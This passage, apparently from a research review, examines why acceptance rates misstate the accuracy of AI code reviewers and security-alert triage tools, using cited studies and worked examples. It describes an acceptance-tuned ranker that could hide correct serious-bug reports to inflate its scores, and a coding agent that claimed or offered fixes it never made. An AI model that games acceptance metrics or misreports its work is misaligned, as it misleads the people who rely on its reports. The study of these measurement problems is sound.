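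Merge rates for whole pull requests are an even less direct measure of accuracy. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. They attribute part of the difference to unhelpful AI comments, which they identified partly by searching for keywords. But they scored comments only on pull requests that projects had closed without merging, so they couldn't show that the merged ones had received better comments. Some pull requests may have no human comments because no maintainer wanted them. Closing a pull request may also be the right response when an AI reviewer correctly finds a fatal flaw in it.

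Developers did not act on about 40% of the human comments in the GitHub Actions study, although some of these were praise or questions. Few people would conclude from this that human reviewers are wrong 40% of the time, and the rates for AI reviewers should be read with the same caution.

The large difference between acceptance rates for human and AI comments doesn't show that human comments are more accurate by the same margin. People are more selective, suggesting code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI agents. Developers can also ignore a bot more easily than a colleague whose approval they need to merge.

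### Correct findings that developers reject

Developers' reasons for rejecting comments are a better guide to a tool's accuracy than the number of rejections. Developers rejected 17,500 (56.3%) of the CodeRabbit comments they answered. Lin and colleagues classified 42.0% of the rejected comments as valid suggestions that conflicted with what the developer wanted. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended handling possible errors in a function that fetched data from a server, and the developer replied that the code was only a prototype.

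They classified the other 58.0% as invalid, but some of these comments were outside the scope of the pull request (10.0% of the rejections) or redundant (4.7%), and such comments can still be right about the code. Only 43.3% of the rejections were for reporting a problem that did not exist, as when CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop that the server already prevented. These false positives make up 24% of the comments with replies, so counting every rejection as an error would more than double the error rate.

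That 24% is based on developers' opinions, and nobody tested the code to see whether they were right. A language model, GPT-5.1, classified nearly all the replies, and its labels agreed substantially with the researchers' own on a sample of 297. The researchers instructed it to treat a reply as a rejection unless the developer intended to act, agreed with the comment or asked a colleague about it, so a developer who only asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment would count as having rejected it.

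Comments with similar acceptance rates can also differ in how often they are wrong. Developers accepted 36.5% of CodeRabbit's comments about how the code worked and rejected 35.1% as invalid. They accepted 35.8% of its comments about how easy the code would be to maintain, but rejected only 25.1% as invalid. Developers' preference for their own approach was a more common reason for rejecting comments about maintenance than comments about how the code worked.

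Over the study's 25 months, the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month. Invalid suggestions also made up a shrinking share of the rejections, which is some evidence that the tool improved. The rise in acceptance alone would not show this, because developers could have become less careful.

In a sample of 383 AI suggestions that developers had not used, Zhong and colleagues found that the suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and that the developer had fixed the problem another way in 24.0%. If the 24.0% figure held for all unused suggestions, developers would have acted on about 37% of the problems raised, not 16.6%. This is a rough estimate because the sample came from conversations in which someone had replied, and at least 85% of conversations started by an AI agent ended with its first comment.

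The reasons developers give also depend on their role in the project. Cynthia and colleagues divided the developers in each project into a core group, the most active fifth, and a peripheral group. In the open threads the researchers read, core developers defended the code as an intentional design decision in 29% of discussions and called the suggestion incorrect in 11%. For peripheral developers, the figures were 17% and 19%. Core developers may know about constraints that neither the AI nor a newcomer can see, so a newcomer might accept a suggestion that a core developer would reject for damaging the design.

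The study doesn't show which group accepts more. Core developers closed 78.1% of the resolved threads that Copilot started, but they may only have written most of the pull requests it commented on. To compare acceptance, we would need to know how many comments each group received.

### What developers accept

Developers tend to accept findings that are easy to act on. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, Copilot had the highest resolution rate (72.9%) and Codex the lowest (54.8%). But 89% of Codex's resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, many of which were about documentation, formatting and alternative ways of writing the code. Someone choosing a tool to find bugs could therefore easily pick the wrong one by relying on these rates.

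Developers accepted 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, and 64.6% of those that did not. They accepted 83.7% of comments without any explanation, most of which were about simple matters such as documentation, formatting and names. These simple comments may well be correct, and fixing a misleading name is worthwhile, but a tool could raise its acceptance rate by posting more of them without finding any more bugs.

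Wrong findings that developers accept are much harder to count from these records, because developers seldom write an explanation when they make a suggested change. Zhong and colleagues measured how 2,125 adopted AI suggestions changed the structure of the code. On average, the AI suggestions increased its complexity and length more than human suggestions did. The extra code could be unnecessary, but a correct fix often makes code longer too, for instance by adding a check for invalid input.

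Interviews give more direct evidence that developers sometimes accept bad advice. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. One interviewee described AI comments that look plausible but make no sense, and said that people "change the code to do it that way and introduce problems." Any record of code changes would count such a change as a success for the AI.

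In the survey, 35% of respondents said AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 54% said the comments missed some important issues at least half the time. But 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse.

Eighty-nine percent of respondents said they had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, though not necessarily every comment. Forty-six percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The response rate was about 9%, and people may overstate how careful they are.

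The survey also gives some reason to doubt comparisons between AI and human comments. Of the respondents who described how they used AI for review, 46% had it generate comments and then chose which to post. If they post the AI's comments from their own accounts, researchers may count those comments as human.

### The same analysis in two settings

An acceptance rate can change greatly while a tool's accuracy stays the same. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Infer, a program that searches code for bugs without running it. At first, Infer analysed Facebook's entire Android codebase every night. Its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it reported to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them, and the engineers acted on almost none.

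The team then had Infer post its reports as comments on new code changes during review. Engineers fixed more than 70% of the reported issues. The analysis was the same, and the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives in both settings.

Distefano and colleagues attribute much of the change to timing. An engineer who receives a report during review is already thinking about the code, while one who receives it later has to stop other work and remember how the code works. Reporting during review also removes the need to find the right person, because the code's author is already taking part.

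If Infer's precision was 80% throughout, engineers' acceptance of its correct reports must have risen from nearly zero to at least 63%, even if they also accepted every wrong one. This was not a controlled experiment, and the nightly reports included old code that had been running for some time, so engineers could reasonably assume that many of its bugs were harmless. New code had no such record. But differences between the bugs seem unlikely to explain a change from almost no fixes to over 70%.

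Google uses the term "effective false positive" for any finding that developers saw and did not act on, whether or not the finding was correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* counts a report of a real bug as an effective false positive if the developer misunderstood it and left the code alone, but does not count a mistaken report if the developer made the change anyway because it improved the code's readability.

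By this definition, nearly all the nightly reports that Facebook assigned were effective false positives, but fewer than 30% of those posted during review were. This measure is useful for comparing the two methods of delivery, since reports that nobody acts on don't improve the code. But the difference doesn't show that Infer had become more accurate.

### A benchmark based on developers' actions

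Some benchmarks use the terms "precision" and "recall" for measures based on developers' responses. The most prominent is *Code Review Bench*, made by Martian, an AI company with no reviewer of its own in the benchmark. Its offline part uses a fixed set of known issues, and its online part tracks how developers respond.

For the online part, Martian collects recent public pull requests that an AI reviewer has commented on. A language model lists the reviewer's suggestions, then lists what the developers fixed in later commits. Another step matches the two lists. Martian defines precision as the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall as the share of fixes that match a suggestion.

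The denominator of this "recall" therefore contains only the fixes that developers made after the AI's review. It leaves out bugs that nobody noticed and bugs that developers noticed but did not fix. It can also include unnecessary changes made because of a wrong comment.

Suppose a set of pull requests contains 100 bugs. An AI reviewer posts 50 comments, 30 of which each identify a different bug, so its true precision is 60% and its true recall is 30%. The benchmark's results would depend on how the developers responded to the comments.

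| What developers do after the review | Benchmark "precision" | Benchmark "recall" |
|---|---|---|
| Fix 20 of the flagged bugs and 20 others | 40% | 50% |
| Fix 20 of the flagged bugs and no others | 40% | 100% |
| Fix 20 of the flagged bugs, make 10 changes suggested by wrong comments, and fix 5 other bugs | 60% | 86% |

In the second row, developers rely on the AI completely and stop looking for other bugs. The AI's measured recall doubles, although it has found no more bugs and 80 remain in the code. In the third row, developers accept wrong comments, which increases both scores.

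The benchmark can also credit the AI with a fix that a human colleague prompted, if both commented on the same problem. Because it scores each reviewer on the pull requests where that reviewer was active, differences between projects can affect the ranking.

Some companies ignore these limitations when they describe the results. Nakatsugawa (2026) wrote that CodeRabbit's product had the highest recall and therefore found more real bugs than any other tool. The claim appears in *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*, a Japanese version of the company's announcement that it had topped the benchmark. CodeAnt writes that if developers act on 52 of 100 comments, precision is 52% and "The rest are noise." By contrast, Qodo, a competitor, describes the online results as "proxies, not ground-truth precision and recall".

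The online benchmark has advantages over companies' own acceptance rates. Martian publishes its method and applies the same definitions to every tool. It also uses recent pull requests, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers during training, which is a risk with the offline set. Martian intends the online and offline parts to check each other, so a tool that scores much better online than offline would deserve a closer look.

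### Choosing comments that developers will accept

Acceptance becomes less informative when a company uses it to decide which findings to show. Atlassian added a machine-learning model, called a comment ranker, that selects its AI code reviewer's comments by predicting which ones developers will resolve. The company reported that the ranker helped raise the comment resolution rate to 40–45%, close to the 45% it measured for human reviewers, while coverage stayed about the same.

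Atlassian also used the resolution rate to measure the ranker's precision. After retraining the ranker on about 53,000 comments instead of about 10,000, it wrote that "model precision quickly recovered", based on the resolution rate's return to about 40%. This is reasonable if precision means how often the ranker is right when it predicts that a developer will resolve a comment. The resolution rate doesn't show how many comments are correct.

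A filter like this probably removes many bad comments. If developers usually reject a type of comment because it is wrong, the ranker can learn to hide that type. But it can also learn to hide correct comments that are hard to act on.

Suppose a reviewer drafts 100 comments. Fifty correctly suggest small improvements to names and documentation, and developers accept 35 of them. The other 50 report serious bugs. Of these, 30 are correct and 20 are wrong, and developers accept 15 of the correct reports and two of the wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is 52%. If a ranker learns to show only the small improvements, acceptance will rise to 70% and precision from 80% to 100%, but the tool will no longer report any of the 30 serious bugs.

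Atlassian's similar coverage does not rule this out if coverage means the number of comments or pull requests, because the tool could post as many comments as before but about less important problems. A better test would be to show developers a random sample of the comments the ranker would have hidden, and have independent experts judge them, to estimate how many correct findings the filter removes.

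Lin and colleagues propose a similar filter for CodeRabbit, trained to predict rejections. Their best model identified 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and 68% of the comments it flagged were in fact rejected. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 76%. Predicting that developers would reject every comment would have scored about 70%, though, because they rejected more than half. In the full study, 42% of the rejected comments were valid, so a filter that predicted rejection perfectly would hide thousands of correct findings.

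Filtering by predicted acceptance still makes sense for comments about style, where the developer's preference largely determines whether a suggestion is useful. For warnings about security flaws or data loss, a company could use a separate filter that estimates whether the warning is correct, even if developers have tended to ignore similar ones.

### When a coding agent makes the change

Developers increasingly ask AI agents to respond to review comments. OpenAI's 52.7% figure includes code changes that developers made with help from Codex, which Trębacz and colleagues say happened often. If the developer read the comment, agreed with it and asked Codex to write the fix, acceptance still reflects human judgment. But if the developer told Codex to deal with all the comments, acceptance reflects at most the agent's judgment.

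An agent instructed to address every comment will accept correct and wrong findings at nearly the same rate, and may scrutinize them even less than a tired person would. Suppose people act on 40% of comments and such agents act on 95%. The overall acceptance rate is about 46% if agents handle 10% of the comments and about 68% if they handle half, even though the AI reviewer has not changed.

Giving the agent permission to reject comments helps only if it can identify the wrong ones. That is doubtful when the same model writes the code, reviews it and decides whether the review is right. If the model misinterprets how a function works, it could post a wrong comment and then accept it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed AI-written code, and 94% of them involved an agent reviewing its own work.

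Agents can also make acceptance more informative. Developers leave some correct findings unfixed because fixing them takes too long, and an agent can do that work for them. It can write a test that fails because of the reported bug, fix the code and run the test again. If the agent changes code only when it can reproduce a problem, acceptance becomes much better evidence that a finding was correct, although bugs that are hard to reproduce would then look like false alarms.

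A reply that a problem has been fixed is weaker evidence. Zhong and colleagues sampled unused suggestions and included a category for cases where someone claimed to have fixed the problem but no commit contained the fix. They also describe a coding agent that offered to create pull requests but could not do so. A study that classified only the replies could count these as acceptance.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 34% of the respondents who described their use of AI had it check whether authors had addressed earlier comments. An AI system could therefore write the code, comment on it, make the requested change and confirm that the change was adequate. The resulting record might look the same as a record of two people discussing the problem.

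When Cynthia and colleagues studied which comments were useful, they tried to separate human decisions from AI ones by excluding about 1,600 comments, or 4% of those resolved, where only an AI agent had closed the thread. This was sensible, but a person can also close a thread without reading the comment after an agent has changed the code. To separate these cases, companies would have to record whether a person had read the comment, who decided to act on it, and whether a test had confirmed the bug before the agent made the change.

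## Field studies and interviews on security alert triage

Security analysts close most alerts, which leaves much less for other people to examine later than the code change a developer makes in response to a review comment.

### How a security centre handles an alert

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers and networks for signs of attack. Others pay an outside company to do this. A detector, which may be a fixed rule or a machine-learning model, raises an alert when it picks up something suspicious, such as one computer contacting hundreds of others within seconds. Software then gathers the alerts from many detectors, removes duplicates and groups those that seem related.

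A first-tier analyst, often a junior one, then checks the computer, the user account and recent activity on both. The analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues, who investigate further and cut off the attacker's access if necessary. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review. If the analyst was wrong to close it, the attack can continue while the centre's records list the alert as harmless.

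Even when one team accepts an alert by escalating it, the next team may ignore it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how this happened at the American retailer Target in 2013. A new detection system flagged the malware that was stealing customers' card details, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alert to a second centre in Minneapolis, which took no action.

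Escalation rates also depend on analysts' incentives. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that analysts at outside providers escalate almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. Other centres judge analysts by how many alerts they close. Fear of penalties or embarrassment raises both *s* and *f*, and judging analysts by closed alerts lowers both, even if the detectors are equally accurate.

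### What analysts mean by a false positive

The title *99% False Positives* comes from a lead analyst who told the researchers, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." The figure was the analyst's impression, not a count. The study consisted of a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21, who worked at seven centres, mostly in Britain.

The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" both for alerts where the detector is wrong and for alerts where it is right about the activity but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. Alahmadi and colleagues call the second kind a "benign trigger". In an example of the first kind, a shop sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alert for an attack on the shop's database because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. In an example of the second, a rule correctly identified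 computers running an outdated and vulnerable version of Java, but many companies knew about theirs and had decided to keep them.

They concluded that most of the supposed 99% were benign triggers. That conclusion also relies on what practitioners said, but it shows why a closed alert is ambiguous evidence. The analyst may have closed it because the detector made a mistake, the activity was harmless in that organisation, or the analyst overlooked an attack. Written explanations don't always make the reason clear. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of how to evaluate analysts' reports, lists calling an alert a false positive without a concrete justification as a defect. One report's only explanation was that the traffic was for business purposes.

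Later papers have sometimes treated the 99% as a measurement. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as empirical evidence of "false-positive rates approaching 99%". Ten of the survey's respondents did estimate how many alerts were legitimate, and their answers varied widely. One said one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200 were legitimate.

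In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and only two disagreed. When asked whether their tools frequently miss attacks, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts may never learn of an attack their tools missed, although they see unnecessary alerts every day.

### A count of alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, quantified what the interviews had described. They worked with the security centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois, and obtained 115.6 million network alerts from between 2018 and 2022. They also had forensic reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of which happened during the period the alerts covered.

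The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. They identified the alerts connected with successful attacks by matching them to the forensic reports. They identified failed attempts from the records of a system that automatically blocks suspicious addresses. Two of the centre's analysts helped them write rules for recognising benign triggers, such as scans by the centre's own security staff.

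| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The precision of these alerts depends on what counts as a correct alert. Precision is about 0.01% if the attack must have succeeded, at least 27% if someone must have tried to attack the network, and at least 76% if the activity only has to match the detector's rule. Analysts who escalated only successful attacks would escalate about one alert in 13,000, and anyone who treated that rate as a measure of accuracy would conclude that the detectors almost never worked.

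Some detectors are designed to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules that security centres use to monitor networks, found that rules that don't make this distinction create significantly more work for analysts. An alert about a failed attack can therefore be correct and still waste an analyst's time.

Even the 0.01% is hard to interpret, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts came from a single attack. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server through an account that had no password, then used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords. If the attacker had triggered no alerts after breaking in, only 13 alerts would have come from successful attacks, so one attacker's behaviour can change the share of alerts that are real by a factor of more than 80.

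The same attack shows how hard it is to say which alerts an analyst should have escalated. The first alert on the day of the break-in came two minutes after the attacker got in, and an analyst recognised the attack about three and a half hours later. But scans from the same address had set off five alerts about a month earlier. Ignoring those was probably reasonable at the time, since the centre received thousands of similar alerts a day.

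The forensic reports also provide some evidence about recall. Four of the 11 successful attacks produced no relevant network alerts. Users noticed something wrong in two of these cases, and other people or tools discovered the other two. The network alerts therefore detected at most seven of the 11 attacks (64%), and true recall could be lower because the reports leave out attacks that nobody noticed. This is a small sample from one centre with an unusually open network, and the centre had other detectors that the study did not cover.

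### Alert fatigue

After automatic blocking, the Illinois centre still had about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine. If all nine spent eight hours every day only on alerts, they would have about 19 seconds for each one. Analysts in this position can't investigate each alert, so they have to decide about whole categories at once.

It is harder to show how much this workload affects the quality of their decisions. *REFINE* (2026), which describes an alert triage system, cites a 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* for the claim that cognitive overload directly makes triage worse. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which centres ignored 62% of alerts, and *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) cites an estimate that up to 67% of security incidents go unresolved.

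These percentages don't measure error or fatigue. An analyst who ignores an alert about a scan they know a colleague is running has made the right decision. Measuring fatigue would require comparing how analysts respond to similar alerts when they have few to handle and when they have many.

Yang and colleagues found indirect evidence that detection depends on human attention. In the reports that gave a time of day, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the centre discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. This pattern probably reflects staffing levels more than fatigue.

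### Matching responses to an alarm's reliability

Experiments on alarms suggest another way a detector's reputation can affect decisions. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms if they expected a quarter to be true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

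Suppose someone does this without any clue about which alarms are true. The table shows what would happen on average.

| True alarms | Alarms answered | Real problems ignored | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with the better all-or-none strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 95% |

The first two columns are identical, so the acceptance rate equals the precision. But the person's choices contain no information about individual alarms. In the earlier notation, *s* and *f* both equal *P*. The evaluator gets the right answer only because the person already knew how reliable the alarms were.

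If analysts are mistaken about how reliable the alerts are, their acceptance rate will mismeasure the tool's accuracy. An analyst who believes that 99% of alerts are false would respond to 1% of them, whether the true precision was 1% or 25%. If a software update doubled the precision, the response rate would not change until the analyst noticed the improvement, which could take a long time when most alerts go uninvestigated.

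Matching is especially harmful when missing a problem is much worse than checking a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a standard formula for deciding when to escalate. If a missed attack is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being real. If 25% of alerts are real and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, the analyst should escalate all of them, but an analyst who matches would close three-quarters.

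Security analysts can usually do better than matching because they can check logs and other evidence. In later alarm experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether the alarms were valid. Matching is therefore most likely to matter when analysts have no time to check, or when an alert doesn't include its cause. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed several analysts who complained about unexplained alerts, including one who said he couldn't have much respect for them.

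### Tools that learn from analysts' decisions

Some AI tools are designed to reduce the workload by predicting what an analyst would do. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one that the security company Sophos uses in its centre. For each new alert, the system uses data on how analysts have recently treated similar alerts, both at the same customer and elsewhere. If it predicts with high confidence that an analyst would close the alert, it closes the alert automatically. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

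A system that copies analysts benefits from their knowledge of the organisation, which a general detector lacks, and can adapt within hours when they start treating a type of alert differently. It should be particularly good at dismissing benign triggers, because analysts dismiss the same ones repeatedly.

When Sophos analysts decline to add an alert to an investigation, the alert is "immediately labelled as benign". A false-negative rate calculated from these labels would show how often the tool closes alerts that analysts would have investigated, but it would leave out every attack that the analysts would also have missed.

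Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts come from real attacks. Analysts escalate 80 of those alerts and 40 harmless ones. One tool copies the analysts exactly, and another escalates only the 100 alerts that come from real attacks.

| | Precision and recall scored against analysts | True precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that copies the analysts | 100% and 100% | 67% and 80% |
| Tool that makes no mistakes | 80% and 67% | 100% and 100% |

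Scoring against the analysts' decisions reverses the ranking, because the perfect tool is marked wrong on the 20 attacks that it caught and they missed, and on the 40 harmless alerts that it closed and they escalated. Overall agreement would also be misleading. In the data that Turcotte and colleagues used to develop their system, analysts had investigated only 13.5% of the alerts, so a tool that closed every alert would have agreed with them 86.5% of the time.

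Automatic closing can also make the analysts' mistakes permanent. If they have repeatedly closed alerts about one type of stealthy attack, the tool may learn to close such alerts before anyone sees them. The analysts would then have no chance to notice and correct their mistake.

Microsoft's guided response system also learns from analysts but leaves the decision to them. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Gharib and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system recommends a grade for each incident, a group of related alerts. The grade can be true positive, false positive or benign positive, so the system separates detector errors from legitimate activity. In tests on hundreds of thousands of incidents that the models had not seen, the recommendations had a precision of 87% and a recall of 41%.

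The labels behind these figures, which Freitas and colleagues call "ground truth", are grades from Microsoft's customers. When the alerts within an incident had different grades, the incident received the majority grade. The researchers removed ungraded incidents, which could introduce verification bias if customers tend to leave certain kinds ungraded, such as confusing ones. The models also take into account which organisation an incident came from. This helps them learn local exceptions, but they could equally learn an organisation's habit of overlooking a certain type of attack.

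As more customers use the system, the labels may become less independent of its recommendations. Microsoft retrains the models every week on past incidents, so a customer who accepts a recommended grade without checking it may be supplying a label for the next version. The system would then appear more accurate as customers checked its grades less carefully.

Freitas and colleagues also report that customers rated 89% of their interactions with the system positively. A system with a recall of 41% can easily receive such ratings.

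Past decisions can also become outdated. *REFINE* points out that centres change their criteria over time, and cites interviews in which managers and analysts at the same centre disagreed about how it should work. A tool could therefore agree with analysts less often because their policy changed, even if it still correctly identified which alerts came from attacks.

Scoring a tool against analysts' decisions is harder still when the tool searches for attacks on its own. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that runs continuously in the background and looks for malicious activity, whereas guided response advises an analyst about an existing incident. If the agent finds something that analysts never examined, there is no past decision to compare the finding with.

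### A benchmark with recorded attacks

Tsegai and colleagues used recordings of computer and network activity in which the attacks were already labelled, so they did not have to rely on analysts' opinions. They replayed four days of activity through ordinary detection software and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. AI agents then investigated each alert by searching the logs, without seeing the labels.

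Agents organised in five common ways missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The researchers' design, in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and another judges the dispute, missed 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of the alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

Because the labels were independent, the researchers could see why agents made mistakes. Agents often treated a search that returned nothing as evidence that an alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found no records. If human analysts also closed alerts after an empty search, a score based on their decisions would count many of these dismissals as correct. Asking agents to review their own work added more errors than it removed, with one method correcting 16 wrong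 decisions but making 79 right ones wrong, and another correcting 25 but making 132 wrong.

The benchmark mostly tests one kind of attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden pages and weaknesses, and only two came from an attempt to gain more powerful access to a computer. Two detection rules about web errors also accounted for 220 of the attack alerts, and neither produced any harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have found 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is slightly better than the new design. The agents did not know this in advance, but the results provide little evidence of how well they would find other kinds of attack.

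The 40% to 70% also should not be compared with the 1.36% for the Sophos system, because the benchmark counts a dismissed scan as a missed attack. At the Illinois centre, scans produced nearly 97% of the alerts about blocked attack attempts, and the centre dealt with them automatically. An analyst may be right to close an alert about a failed scan, even though the activity was malicious. Someone still has to judge whether an attack deserved an analyst's time, because the recorded label shows only whether the alert came from an attack.

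### What analysts say about AI and what researchers have measured

The mammogram experiments showed that experts can follow wrong advice from AI, and security practitioners worry about the same problem. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations who had experience with large language models. They said that as they hand over more work to these models, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks that people miss because they rely too much on the AI. Most thought the models were useful for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, but rejected them for central decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents.

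The interviewers raised over-reliance themselves, as one of five risks they defined and asked every participant to assess, which may have made it more prominent. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners take the risk seriously, but they can't show how often analysts accept a wrong answer.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, observed what analysts did. Two doctoral students spent 14 months working as first-tier analysts in a university's security centre, where most of their colleagues were also students. They built an AI assistant that searches the relevant logs and drafts a report on each alert. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in the report that closed the alert.

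This is an acceptance rate. The study measured whether analysts used the assistant, how they changed its behaviour and how much time it saved, but not whether its conclusions were right. Analysts could choose when to use it and may have avoided it for difficult alerts. They could also use the evidence it collected but reach a different conclusion.

These analysts seem to have been fairly careful. The researchers told them to treat the output as support for their own decision, and found that they used the assistant more when they could easily verify its work. The researchers therefore had the assistant present evidence in the same form as a manual investigation and add screenshots of its sources. But analysts could also easily paste this evidence into a report without verifying it, and the reuse rate would be the same whether or not they had checked it.

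Acceptance rates are particularly uninformative in alert triage because attacks are so rare. Suppose an assistant labels 10,000 alerts harmless, but 20 of them come from attacks. Analysts accept 95% of its correct verdicts. If they catch none of its 20 mistakes, the overall acceptance rate is 95.0%. If they catch all 20, it is 94.8%, only 0.2 percentage points lower.

Banstola and colleagues measured how long analysts took with the assistant, but relied on analysts' own estimates of how long the same work took without it. By this comparison, the most frequent users saved about 30% to 50% of their time. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* studies how Microsoft's Copilot affects the time that centres take to resolve incidents. Resolving incidents faster is valuable, but analysts can also save time by checking less.

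*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar project at a multinational company. Two researchers spent six months with its security team and developed AI tools with the analysts, who were sceptical at first but continued to use them. Continued use shows that the analysts found the tools worthwhile, but not that their decisions improved. Hahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a different AI tool explained its output but did not make analysts more accurate.

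In some centres, analysts may rarely ask AI for a verdict. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over 10 months. The analysts mainly wanted help understanding technical data and writing clearly, and they made the decisions themselves. An analyst could still rely too much on the model by believing its explanation that a malicious command was harmless, but a record of accepted verdicts would not include that mistake.

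None of these field studies measures how often analysts accept wrong verdicts from AI. To do so, researchers would need to know which verdicts were wrong, including those on alerts that everyone had agreed to close. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that misleading confidence scores lead to more missed attacks, but they simulated their analysts. In the misleading condition, they assumed that an analyst would escalate an alert only if the AI's score was at least 0.7, instead of the usual 0.5, and raising the threshold cannot reduce the number of missed attacks. They describe a plan for testing the idea with people but have no results from it.

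## Study designs that measure precision and recall directly

Researchers can measure precision by checking a tool's findings against a reference standard. To measure recall, they also have to look for what the tool missed, which is usually harder.

### Blinded judgment of accepted and rejected findings

Experts can judge a random sample of findings that includes both accepted and rejected ones, without knowing which are which. Suppose engineers accept 600 of a tool's 1,000 findings and reject 400, and experts check 100 from each group. They confirm 80 of the accepted findings and 45 of the rejected ones, which implies that 480 accepted findings and 180 rejected findings are correct. Precision is therefore 66%, but the experts would have put it at 80% if they had checked only accepted findings. The same data can be used to calculate *s* and *f*, because engineers accepted 480 of the 660 correct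 findings (73%) and 120 of the 340 wrong ones (35%).

To evaluate OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues counted code changes and also had people grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When given only the proposed change, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. A version trained for code review made fewer incorrect comments.

Experts often disagree about how to classify an AI reviewer's comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had three developers independently classify 60 such comments, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Running the code can settle some of these disputes, since a test that fails because of the reported bug is stronger evidence than a majority vote.

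AI judges would be much cheaper than experts, but they tend to rate wrong findings as correct. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,199 review comments on Python projects, with labels from human experts. People wrote 829 of the comments, and the experts judged 764 of these technically correct and 65 incorrect. The researchers made the other 370, all incorrect, by taking correct comments and reversing a statement, naming the wrong piece of code or attaching the comment to a different place.

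On the 359 comments reserved for testing, the best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, identified 98.7% of the correct comments but only 20.8% of the incorrect ones. Claude Opus 5 identified 11.5% of the incorrect comments, and a smaller model that the researchers trained to look for evidence in the codebase identified 37.7%. In the acceptance equation, GLM-5.3 has an *s* of 0.99 and an *f* of 0.79, so if it graded a tool with a precision of 60%, the estimated precision would be about 91%. Most of the incorrect comments were artificial and the rest came from people, so AI judges might do better or worse on the mistakes AI reviewers make.

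### Random audits of unflagged items

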